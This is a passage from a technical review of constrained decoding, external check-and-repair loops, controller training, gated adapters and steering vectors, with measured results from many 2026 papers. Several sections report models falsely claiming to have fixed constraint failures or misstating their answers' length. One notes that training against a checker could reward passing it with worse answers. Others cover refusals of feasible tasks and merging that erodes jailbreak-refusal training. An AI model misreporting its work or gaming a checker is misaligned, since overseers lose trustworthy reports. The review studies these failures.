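The mask guarantees that the software always receives one of two answers, but whether the answer is right depends on the model and its training. Qwen3-1.7B had a false-positive rate of 38.2% before fine-tuning, and training an adapter reduced it to 4.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute the 38.2% partly to wordy answers that ignored the two options, which a mask would have prevented. They may therefore have tested the untrained model without a mask, and some of the improvement may come from the format.

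### Copying a text exactly

Some masks depend on the input as well as a fixed format. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) asked models to repeat a passage word for word and put tags around parts such as names or the answer to a question. At each step, their program allows only tokens that continue the passage exactly or belong to a valid tag. If the passage is "You may cancel within 14 days" and the model has copied "You may cancel", it can continue with " within" or the shorter piece " with", or open a tag, but it can't write " after". The program allows the end marker only when the copy is complete.

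Small models need the mask. On LegalQAEval, a set of questions about legal passages, 99% of Gemma 4 E2B's outputs without the mask failed to reproduce the passage. They stopped after 32 tokens on average. With the mask, 56 of 255,312 outputs (0.022%) failed across all the models and datasets. None of the 56 contained a copying error. They failed because the model either never finished its reasoning or reached the token limit partway through the answer.

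The mask was much less successful at making the model tag the right words. The next table gives F1 scores for Gemma 4 E2B on a scale of 0 to 100, based on how many characters the model's tags shared with the correct ones. For the last column, the model instead wrote a JSON list of the parts it had found, each with a few surrounding words so that software could locate it.

| Task | Tags, no mask | Tags, mask | JSON list |
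|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news stories | 11.3 | 56.4 | 71.5 |
| Answers in legal passages | 2.1 | 11.2 | 38.6 |
| Errors in learners' essays | 0.7 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Toxic words in comments | 28.7 | 13.2 | 32.5 |

The mask helped on three of these tasks, but the JSON list did better on all four. Štulc and Drchal found that their method tended to tag too much. On the legal passages, the parts it tagged averaged 138 characters, while the correct ones averaged 63. The model can open a tag at almost every word as it copies, and the mask doesn't restrict tags to the right places.

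On the toxic comments, the mask more than halved the score. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which treated a failed copy as having no tags. Annotators marked no toxic words in almost half of the comments, so a failed copy of one of these could keep a wrong tag from being counted.

How masked tags compare with JSON depends on the model. On the legal passages, Qwen3.8-27B scored 41.8 with masked tags and 17.4 with a JSON list. Across the models tested with JSON lists, software couldn't find 22.4% of the listed parts in those passages, because the surrounding words didn't match the text.

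The mask had no measurable effect on generation speed (19.5 tokens per second with it, 19.4 without). But copying the whole passage takes time. On the legal passages, masked tagging without reasoning generated 3.6 times as many tokens as the JSON list.

The provider could use the same idea for account numbers by allowing only numbers that appear in the customer's message. This would rule out invented numbers, but if the message also contained an invoice number, the model could still copy that instead. If the customer has logged in, the software can fill in the account number itself.

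### What a fixed format costs

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes the answers themselves worse. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic questions. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding a mask lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports almost the opposite for 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON reduced accuracy little or not at all, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B.

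Nguyen and colleagues found that masks generally matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names. Qwen3-1.7B first reasoned freely, and a second model extracted the answer. Masking the extracted answer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count a correct answer in broken JSON. Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers, so fixing the format did not count in the mask's favor. Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured accuracy both ways in three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. A mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only answers that software could use counted as correct, accuracy fell only from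 12.0% to 11.0%.

A mask can also prevent the model from working through a problem before it answers. If the reply must begin with an opening brace and the schema has only an answer field, the model has nowhere to write intermediate steps. This may explain some of the larger losses on maths problems.

Neither explanation fits Ray's result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. With instructions alone, all of its outputs were valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask for the same schema, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry.

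By the inequality above, a mask that blocks only invalid outputs shouldn't cause this, because the correct entries were already valid and masking can't make them less likely. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompt, the sampling settings, or a mask that allowed fewer layouts than the schema, such as only one order of fields. All 104 wrong entries in the masked test had the wrong duration, and only two had another error, so a systematic cause also seems likely.

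Masks that are too narrow can make a model's output much worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) compared masks that covered a programming language's full syntax with masks that left out permitted features. The full masks increased Gemma-2-2B's rate of exact matches by 53%. The incomplete masks reduced the share of working programs by up to 97%, and the most harmful omission was the optional space before an equals sign. When the mask blocks that space, a model that usually writes it has to continue from text it would rarely have produced.

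A mask that matches the schema exactly can still allow wrong content. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of tool calls with valid names, fields and types but wrong argument values.

Letting the model solve the problem before the mask takes effect avoids some of the accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer in the required format. In Ray's smaller test of four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method and 26.8% when the mask applied from the start, with nearly all outputs valid in both cases. The second pass takes more time and can't correct a wrong answer from the first. A provider that checks only whether outputs are valid would have missed the wrong meeting times, so its tests need to compare the arguments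 with the customer's request.

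## Checking and repairing answers outside the model

Code can check ordinary answers as well as tool calls. If a customer asks the internet provider for five tips in under 300 characters, a program can count the tips and characters in the model's answer. It can then deliver the answer, return it to the model for repair, or tell the customer what is missing. Such checks become more useful as a message includes more requirements, because even very large models rarely satisfy many of them together.

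### Up to twelve instructions at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models. The smallest with a published size has 70 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a short text that satisfied 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types, such as using an exact number of words, putting sentences in alphabetical order, or avoiding digits. One program checked whether the text met each constraint, and another discarded combinations that no text could satisfy.

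The 15 models satisfied a single constraint 70.7% of the time. When given eight, they satisfied each constraint 40.7% of the time on average, but all eight together only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% full compliance at seven constraints, and 12 models did so at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting several constraints at once is roughly the product of their success rates. The pooled average shouldn't be used in this calculation because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. Raising that average, 40.7%, to the eighth power gives 0.08%, far below the actual 5.7%.

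Performance on single constraints poorly predicted performance on several at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 90.5% of constraints given alone and 30.2% of those given in groups of eight, while Claude 4.7 Opus went from 78.9% to 66.3%. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two rates is only about 0.28. One reason is that some constraints need continuous tracking. A model can avoid a forbidden word without counting, and the satisfaction rate for that constraint barely fell as others were added. The rate for constraints on the number of words, sentences or paragraphs fell about twice as fast as the rate for constraints on particular words and letters.

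Models also failed for reasons that have little to do with combining instructions. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on possible tasks were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags in only 47% of responses, so the checker often scored its reasoning as well. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva let it write 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. The decline with more constraints is well supported, but the ranking of the models is much less certain.

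Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, which can hide failures. A 48-word text scores 0.96 against a 50-word requirement, even though it breaks the instruction. When the models had to write without repeating any word, their average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of the texts complied. Vasileva therefore warns that such scores can overstate compliance by up to 50 percentage points. Using a language model as the judge can also overstate compliance. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that in Harada and colleagues' tests with ten instructions, full compliance was 65.7% when scored by a judge model but 21.3% when checked by a program.

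Some combinations fail because of the particular instructions in them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as pure JSON with a Markdown heading. About 12% of the rest succeeded together significantly less often than their separate success rates predicted, though the share depends on the statistical test. Requests for exactly five bullet points and for a section on assumptions never succeeded together. Vasileva found near-independence, but had first removed incompatible combinations, including about 98% of the sets of twelve. Customers' messages are not filtered this way.

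In Vasileva's tests, taking the best of five attempts raised full compliance by at most 22 to 24 points. Independent attempts would have raised it by over 50, but the models tended to repeat the same failure. Asking them to plan first did not help. Anand and Chattaraj had more success with weaker models by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise the instructions once, before use. This raised GPT-5-mini's instruction-following rate by 11 points but made no clear difference to Sonnet itself.

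### One request through a check-and-repair system

An outside program can give the model a description of its error, which a bare retry does not. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, tested such a program on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 329 Chinese prompts and no training. This check-and-retry loop is not new, but Yuan reports its overhead and failures in unusual detail.

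Suppose a customer writes, in Chinese, "Give me five points on improving my Wi-Fi, in under 300 characters."

1. Fixed rules read the message and extract two requests: five items, and a maximum length of 300 characters. No language model takes part in this step.
2. The support model writes an answer. The program can count characters and items during writing and decide when the answer may end.
3. A separate checker measures the answer. It counts each Chinese character as one, counts each unbroken run of Latin letters or digits as one, and ignores punctuation. Suppose it finds four points and 340 characters, so both requests have failed.
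4. The program starts a repair, using one of three strategies.

The first strategy sends the model the failures and their target values and asks it to rewrite the whole answer once. The second, a local patch, changes only the part that failed, if the program can locate it. The third tries simple mechanical fixes and the local patch, and accepts the result only if every request then passes. Otherwise it returns the original answer.

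The cautious strategy is a gate that accepts a patched answer only if it meets every constraint. If the patch produced five points in 310 characters, the customer would still get the original four points in 340 characters. The version Yuan tested also doesn't notify the customer that the answer fell short. The checker treats "five points" as "at least five", so an answer with seven would pass.

### How many answers passed

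Yuan counted an answer as fully compliant if it satisfied every request that the rules had detected. Each cell gives the number of fully compliant answers out of 329, first from the model alone and then with whole-answer rewriting. The columns differ because Yuan found mistakes in the checker and then in the length control.

| Model | Original checker | Corrected checker | Corrected checker and length control |
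|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 160 → 248 | 167 → 233 | 167 → 259 |
| 7B | 186 → 267 | 209 → 263 | 209 → 284 |
| 14B | 192 → 256 | 215 → 268 | 215 → 281 |
| 7B reasoning | 141 → 216 | 170 → 217 | 170 → 238 |

In the last column, the 3-billion-parameter model with repair scores higher than the 14-billion-parameter model without it. All the gains are far too large to be chance, but the counts are slightly inflated both with and without repair, because the rules found no request to check in 25 of the prompts and these always count as compliant. The same checker triggers the repairs and scores the answers, so an answer that already passes is never rewritten, and the gain mainly measures how often a failing answer can be made to pass that checker.

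To test whether a second attempt was enough, Yuan told the 7-billion-parameter model only to answer again and meet all the requirements. Twelve answers became compliant and ten stopped being compliant, a net gain of two. The reasoning model had a net gain of six, which could also be due to chance. The full system did much better with the same number of attempts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from naming the failure and how much from the length control.

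Restating the requests in the prompt before the first attempt helped somewhat more. The 7-billion-parameter model's compliant answers rose from 209 to 225 without repair, and to 289 with repair.

Repair also worked in *From Associations to Activations* (2026) on a simpler task, where models had to pick exactly two words from a list. A program flagged invalid answers, restated the rules and allowed up to five retries. Seven of eight models ended with 96% to 99% valid answers, but Mistral 7B improved only from 81.8% to 86.8%.

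### What repair costs

Reading and checking took less than 0.04 seconds per prompt. Rewriting took much longer, adding between 43% (for the reasoning model) and 66% (for the 3-billion-parameter model) to the average generation time. With repair, the 3-billion-parameter model took about 31 seconds per answer on Yuan's machine, while the 14-billion-parameter model took 25 seconds without it. The smaller model was therefore slower here, though it still needs less memory. Yuan took these timings before correcting the length control.

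Repairs also made the answers' content worse. A Claude model and a GPT model judged 60 answers from each of two Qwen models, all to prompts that had triggered a repair. Claude considered 42 of the 3-billion-parameter model's original answers usable. Whole-answer rewriting made 22 of those unusable, the local patch 19, and the cautious strategy 9. Claude considered 49 of the 14-billion-parameter model's original answers usable, and the three strategies made 33, 26 and 12 of those unusable, respectively. GPT accepted fewer answers but ranked the strategies in the same order. Repairs made at most three unusable answers usable in any group.

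The cautious strategy accepts a repair only if it passes every check, yet it still does damage, so a repair can make an answer compliant but worse. In our example, a model can reach five points by splitting one tip in two, or meet the limit by dropping the explanation that made a tip useful.

This damage may explain why better compliance did not clearly lead to more acceptable answers. Yuan's annotators also compared answers to 90 prompts that had triggered repairs, without knowing which answers were repaired. Claude accepted only the whole-answer rewrite on 30 prompts and only the original on 26. GPT accepted only the rewrite on 16 and only the original on 22. When Yuan disqualified answers shorter than the customer had asked for, the rewrites led with both annotators, but neither lead was statistically significant. The paper's more favourable headline comparison counts the system as successful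 if any of its three strategies produced an acceptable answer, but a customer receives only one answer.

The benefit also depends on how often people make such requests. In earlier reports, Yuan found almost no effect on samples of real Chinese conversations, mostly because few of the conversations contained explicit requests. The internet provider's own eighty-word limit, by contrast, applies to every reply.

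### Requests that the rules misread

The reading step can miss requests in unfamiliar wording. In two tests with new phrasings, Yuan's rules recognised 22 of 35 requests and then 32 of 38. A missed request isn't checked or counted in the compliance scores, so the scores can look good even when the customer's request goes unmet. Length tags had the same problem.

The rules also sometimes acted on requests that no one had made. Each test included 40 trap sentences, which mention something like a request without making one, and the rules wrongly acted on six of the 40 in each test. For example, a customer might write, "Your last agent told me to keep my complaint under 100 characters." If the program applies that limit to the reply, it can spoil a good answer. Yuan considers this worse than missing a request. A language model might recognize more phrasings, but it would make errors of its own,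 and its decisions would be harder to trace.

Three times, a contradictory request that was hard or impossible to meet caused the reasoning model to keep reasoning until it ran out of tokens, so the customer would have received an empty reply. The rules recognised 13 of 15 conflicts in one test and 8 of 10 in the other, with no false alarms, but Yuan had not yet made the system ask the user about the conflicts it detected.

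### Models' claims about their own answers

The simplest alternative to a checker is to ask the model whether it followed the instructions. Yuan gave the 7-billion-parameter model a list of failures with their target values and told it to fix only those and report on each. Its reports marked 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them were still broken. Thirteen of its 27 responses contained the report but no answer, which may account for many of the 18. In nine responses, it broke something that had previously passed. Yuan could use none of the 27 responses, though the experiment is small and items from the same response are not independent.

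Models also produced false statements about the length of their answers without being asked about it. A program found 29 answers that included their length or a statement that they had met the length request. Of these statements, 12 were true, 16 were false and one could not be checked. One answer with a stated length of more than 501 characters had 438.

False claims were less common in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), where a Qwen model with access to a checking tool made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 first responses and a Gemma model made none. The Qwen model corrected all 33 when it received evidence against them. In both this study and Yuan's, the model did better with an outside measurement than with its own assessment. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) recommends testing models' self-reports against partial test suites, constraint checks or the state of a simulator.

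Asking a model to criticise and revise its own work has produced mixed results. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), the apparent gains from self-correction in small and medium-sized models come almost entirely from repairing the answer's format, with little change in the reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-correction fixed more answers than it broke, but over repeated rounds the models became worse at recognising correct answers, so these went through further revisions that could make them wrong.

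*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training to do so. For a character count, though, a few lines of code are more reliable and need very little compute.

### Correcting the checker

A programmed checker can be wrong too. Yuan had Claude and GPT audit 214 of the original checker's verdicts. Claude judged only 30 of the 94 audited verdicts that an answer had broken a request about its structure, such as the number of items, to be right. It attributed 49 of the errors to wrong measurement, such as failing to recognise a numbered list, and 15 to rules that misread the prompt. Verdicts on simpler requests, such as length, were mostly reliable.

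Such errors can make a repair loop harmful. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) separates the checker's mistakes from the repairer's. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are valid before a round of repair. The checker wrongly rejects a share $\alpha$ of the valid answers and wrongly accepts a share $\beta$ of the invalid ones. The repairer fixes a share $r$ of the invalid answers it receives and breaks a share $d$ of the valid ones. After one round, the share of valid answers is

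$$q' = q + (1-q)(1-\beta)\,r - q\,\alpha\,d$$

For example, a checker might catch 90% of invalid answers and wrongly reject 5% of valid ones, and a repairer might fix half of the invalid answers it receives and break 30% of the valid ones. If 60% of answers are valid at the start, one round of checking and repair raises that share to about 77%. As more answers become valid, each further round has fewer to fix and more to break, so the loop should stop when the expected gain reaches zero.

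In Yuan's audit, wrong verdicts about structure outnumbered right ones by 64 to 30. At that ratio, a repairer must fix broken answers at more than twice the rate at which it breaks sound ones for the loop to improve results overall.

The corrections raised Yuan's scores for the models alone, because the original checker had failed many good answers. The corrected checker also no longer counted punctuation towards length, but the program that controlled length during writing still did. For a minimum of 300 characters, that program might accept a text with 30 punctuation marks and 270 other characters, which the corrected checker would fail. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain from repair therefore fell from 81 answers to 54. The gain was 75 once both parts counted length the same way and the system generated new answers.

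The main result survived, but Yuan's conclusion that local patches were better than whole-answer rewrites at producing usable, compliant answers did not. By Claude's labels, patches won 17 to 6 under the original checker, 15 to 6 under the corrected one, and 8 to 5 after the length fix. The last two margins are not statistically significant.

The corrected checker agreed with 173 of 176 audited verdicts, but Yuan had used those verdicts to correct it, so its accuracy on new answers is unknown. Outsiders can rescore the published answers but can't run the system on new ones, because Yuan has not released the reading rules. An audit of an earlier version of Vasileva's benchmark also found problems in about 10% of reported failures. Notes such as "I avoided the letter j" caused many of these problems by breaking the rule that the rest of the text had followed.

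### Training a model to work with controllers

Yuan's models had no training in responding to a checker's messages. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) describes CALM, a method for this kind of training. A controller is a program that calls a model one or more times to solve a problem. It consists of modules and a control flow. Each module gives the model a role, an instruction and a fixed set of output fields. For example, a solver returns its reasoning and an answer, and a critic returns feedback and a judgement on whether the answer is correct. The control flow is the code that determines which module runs next and what input it receives.

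In one controller, the solver answers a question and the critic reviews the answer. If the critic approves it, the program stops. Otherwise the program sends the critic's feedback to the solver, which can try again up to twice. Other controllers use the same modules in a different order, or add debaters, a judge, or a module that first states the relevant principles. Each controller uses one model for every role.

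CALM's hypothesis is that a model that learns the modules well can work in arrangements it has never seen, much as a model with control codes might follow new combinations of codes. The researchers trained an adapter for Llama 3.2 3B on 2,048 school maths problems with six controllers. The objective is the average reward over controllers and problems:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[R(\tau)]$$

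Here $C$ is the set of controllers, $x$ a problem, $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $\tau$ the whole record of one run. The reward $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong. Small penalties at each turn discourage broken JSON and missing or extra fields.

The program runs a controller eight times on each problem and compares the runs. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, run $i$ receives the weight

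$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of the eight runs are correct, each correct run gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of correct runs more likely and that of wrong runs less likely, and limits how far each update can move the model. Every turn in a run gets the same weight, so a critic's bad advice counts as good if the solver ignores it and reaches the right answer. This makes the critic's role harder to learn.

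### Controllers absent from training

The researchers tested three controllers that rearranged familiar modules and three that added new modules, such as a teacher and a student. The table gives average accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. "Mixed" training uses every turn as it comes, and "adaptive" training gives less weight to modules that produce large updates.

| Training | Six training controllers | New arrangements | New modules |
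|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 43.4 | 58.1 |
| Solver only | 71.0 | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| Principles, then solver | 71.1 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Solver with critic | 36.3 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| Six controllers, mixed | 73.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Six controllers, adaptive | 73.7 | 70.7 | 69.9 |

Training on several controllers carried over to new arrangements, but it beat the best single-controller training by only about 2.4 points. A third variant, which trained one module type at a time, scored 65.8% on new arrangements, below two of the single-controller models. The adaptive variant did best on familiar modules but did worse than solver-only training on new ones.

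One of the three new arrangements, a vote among five solver attempts, was hardly a new test. The researchers report always choosing the most probable token during evaluation, which would make the attempts nearly identical, and the vote's scores were within about a point of those for a single attempt. On the other two arrangements, the mixed and adaptive variants averaged 67.1%, compared with 65.2% for the best model trained on one controller. The gains on harder problems are also uncertain, since the largest, 7.5 points on a competition set called AMC 2023, corresponds to about three problems.

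### Alternatives or complements

CALM's results can also show whether a controller still helps a suitably trained model. The next table compares four of the training controllers, again by accuracy in percent.

| Training | Solver alone | Solver and critic | Role choice, then solver | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 49.7 | 25.6 | 36.7 |
| Solver only | 75.7 | 57.7 | 76.9 | 74.2 |
| Six controllers, mixed | 76.5 | 66.1 | 78.8 | 77.5 |

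Adding a critic nearly tripled the untrained model's score, but after solver-only training, the same critic lowered accuracy by 18 points. The untrained model probably made more errors in the required JSON than in the arithmetic, so a second attempt gave it another chance to produce a readable answer. Training removed most of the formatting errors, and the critic then introduced more errors than it fixed. In this case, training was a better alternative to runtime control.

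Training on all six controllers made the critic less harmful, but the model still did better without it. Choosing a role or holding a debate added one or two points to the trained model's score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the hypothesis that later training may already supply much of what elaborate controllers once added for strong coding agents.

A checker that measures the answer with code has information that the model may lack. Yuan's system with the corrected length control fixed 57% of the 3-billion-parameter model's non-compliant answers, 63% of the 7-billion-parameter model's and 58% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. The larger models failed less often, but the system repaired a similar share of their failures. If training had the same effect as increasing model size, a provider that halved its failures by training could still fix over half of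 the rest with a checker. Some failures are harder to repair, however, and the repair rate for the reasoning model was only 43%.

Some procedures may also be impossible to train into a single pass. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out each step of a controller may be unable to represent the whole computation. Such a model might need the outside program no matter how many examples of the program's results it is trained on.

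CALM's controllers can include ordinary code, but nobody has yet tested its training with a checker like Yuan's. The provider could train its model on the checker's real messages, such as "four points, five requested". The reward would have to cover the content of the repaired answer as well as the number of points, or training could make the model better at passing the checker with worse answers.

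## Gates inside the model that select which adaptation acts

A gate inside the model controls how strongly each of several trained changes applies to the current input. It acts earlier than a checker outside the model, which usually corrects an answer after the model has written it. The internet provider might want to run one model with two adapters, one for billing questions and one for faults.

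### Merged and gated adapters

The simplest way to combine adapters is to merge them by adding their updates to the original weights once, before the model runs:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i a_i B_i A_i$$

The numbers $a_i$ are fixed, so every input gets the same mixture. A gated model keeps the adapters separate and computes their weights from the input $x$:

$$y = W_0 x + \sum_i g_i(x)\, B_i A_i x$$

The gate can select one adapter, giving it a weight of 1 and the rest 0, or blend several. *Model Merging* (2026) calls this routing-based merging. A merged model runs as fast as the original, while a gated one has to keep all its adapters in memory and run the gate.

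Suppose the billing adapter makes replies brief and the fault adapter makes them detailed. Two numbers in the model's activations matter here. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for every customer question. The second, $x_2$, is 1 for billing questions and −1 for faults. Both adapters respond only to $x_1$. The billing adapter adds 2 to the score for a brief reply, and the fault adapter subtracts 2. Merged with equal weights, they cancel on every question:

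$$\tfrac12 (2)(1) + \tfrac12 (-2)(1) = 0$$

If brief and detailed replies were equally likely before, they still are. A gate that reads $x_2$ and selects one adapter makes a brief reply 88% likely for a billing question and 12% likely for a fault.

Neither adapter learned to use $x_2$, because $x_2$ was constant within each adapter's training examples. A single adapter trained on both kinds of question could have learned to use it and would then need no gate. The cancellation therefore comes from training the adapters separately and then merging them.

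Adapters can interfere with each other without being exact opposites. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B by simple addition lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7% to 60.3% and on HumanEval from 62.8% to 44.5%. Two methods that merge adapters more carefully kept the GSM8K score within a standard error of the original. When one of the four adapters was defective, the loss on GSM8K roughly doubled to 21.7 points, so a provider should test each adapter alone before blaming the merge.

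### A safety skill lost in merging

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested how merging models affects safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, changing all the weights instead of adding adapters. They trained one copy to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They then merged the two copies, giving each the same weight in the merge. The table gives percentages.

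| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged, DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

TIES drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts in favour of the larger side. DARE-TIES does the same after dropping some changes at random. A fourth method gave nearly the same results as the plain average.

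The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel. But the refusal update was four to five times as large as the other in every layer. If two perpendicular updates have lengths 1 and 4.5, their average points almost entirely along the larger one, and the cosine between them is 0.98.

The difference in training data size doesn't fully explain the poor grading. The refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading copy on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples as well, the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. A plain average also halves each update, and the researchers did not test the grading update alone at half strength, so some of the loss may come from the halving rather than from the other copy.

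Random grades would be right about 25% of the time, so most of the merged models' answers were probably not valid grades. The models might still have recognised harm internally but responded with a refusal, which would be just as bad for a provider that relies on the grades.

An average score could hide this loss. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result across tasks, partly because merging a safety adapter with others can dilute its effect. Merging by plain averaging kept 92% of the refusal copy's score but only 16% of the grading copy's. A gate that always selected the right copy would keep both scores in full. Selecting the right copy would be easy if the provider's own software requested the grades, because the request could specify which copy to use.

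### Separate modules for helpful, harmless and honest answers

In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) present TrinityX, which uses a gate to combine separate low-rank modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, three aims that can conflict. For Llama 2 7B, they trained the helpfulness module on 20,000 instructions with answers, the harmlessness module on 27,186 safe question-answer pairs, and the honesty module on half of TruthfulQA.

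In each layer, a router reads the activations $h$ and computes a score $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$ for each module. A softmax turns the scores into proportions $\pi_i$, and the layer's combined output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \pi_i\, \tilde\gamma_i\, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the output of module $i$ and $\tilde\gamma_i$ is a fixed weight for its aim. All three modules therefore contribute to every token, in proportions that depend on the text so far.

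The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, and a safety classifier counted unsafe answers. The honesty score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Version | Helpfulness wins (%) | Unsafe answers (%) | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.75 | 41.03 | 40.66 |
| Helpful training only | 88.98 | 33.33 | 40.65 |
| Harmless training only | 81.50 | 23.10 | 80.17 |
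| Honest training only | 85.51 | 2.13 | 63.01 |
| Three modules with router | 93.33 | 23.17 | 75.00 |
| Full TrinityX | 96.75 | 30.03 | 98.66 |
| H³Fusion | 80.00 | 28.80 | 41.73 |

The full version of TrinityX adds more fine-tuning and extra terms to the router's loss. It was the most helpful and honest version, but it gave more unsafe answers than the simpler router or H³Fusion, an earlier system that combines separately trained models. Aligner, a separate method for making answers harmless, gave unsafe answers 7.20% of the time but won 25.40% of the helpfulness comparisons.

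The 2.13% for honest training is hard to interpret, because the same training left 31% to 34% of answers unsafe in three other 7-billion-parameter models. On HoneSet, a benchmark not used in training, the full system scored 66.08 for honesty, well above the base model's 36.75.

These comparisons don't show that gating beats merging. Kashyap and colleagues rejected a plain sum of the modules because they expected interference, but they never tested it. In their closest comparison, they removed the router but didn't explain how the modules were combined without it. Unsafe answers rose from 23.17% to 31.17%, and the honesty score fell from 75.00 to 55.19. But when they used ordinary fine-tuning instead of the separate modules, adding the router increased unsafe answers from 34.98% to 40.98%.

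### Steering vectors with learned strengths

A gate can also control a change to the model's activations instead of its weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, averaged a model's activations over 900 texts with an attribute, such as being in German, and over 900 without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $d_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The ungated method adds it at a constant strength $\gamma$:

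$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma\, d_\ell$$

This pushes just as hard when the model is already writing German as when it is drifting into English. A contextual gate instead computes the strength from the current activations:

$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell$$

This closely resembles the rank-1 adapter that made models misbehave in Turner and colleagues' experiments, but it adds a constant, and its output direction stays fixed during training. Each gate needed 60 training examples, plus 20 to decide when to stop training, and took about four minutes to train on one graphics card.

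To control two attributes, the software adds both vectors. The gates then interact, because each one receives activations that the other has already changed in earlier layers. A gate trained alone was not trained on such activations, and Peng and colleagues' separately trained safety tokens have a similar problem. Gurgurov and colleagues tried two remedies. Joint training starts from the separate gates and trains them further with both active. Sequential training keeps the first gate fixed and adjusts only the second.

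The tests covered nine models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and paired each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours, such as being formal or funny. The score is a harmonic mean, which is low if any part is low. For example, parts of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Average of nine models | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
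| Constant strength | 49.6 | 47.3 | 64.7 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
| Sequentially trained gates | 78.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 | 77.1 | 82.5 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

The average was almost 18 points higher with joint training than with separately trained gates, and 13.5 points higher with sequential training. In Gemma 2 9B, separately trained gates did worse than no gates.

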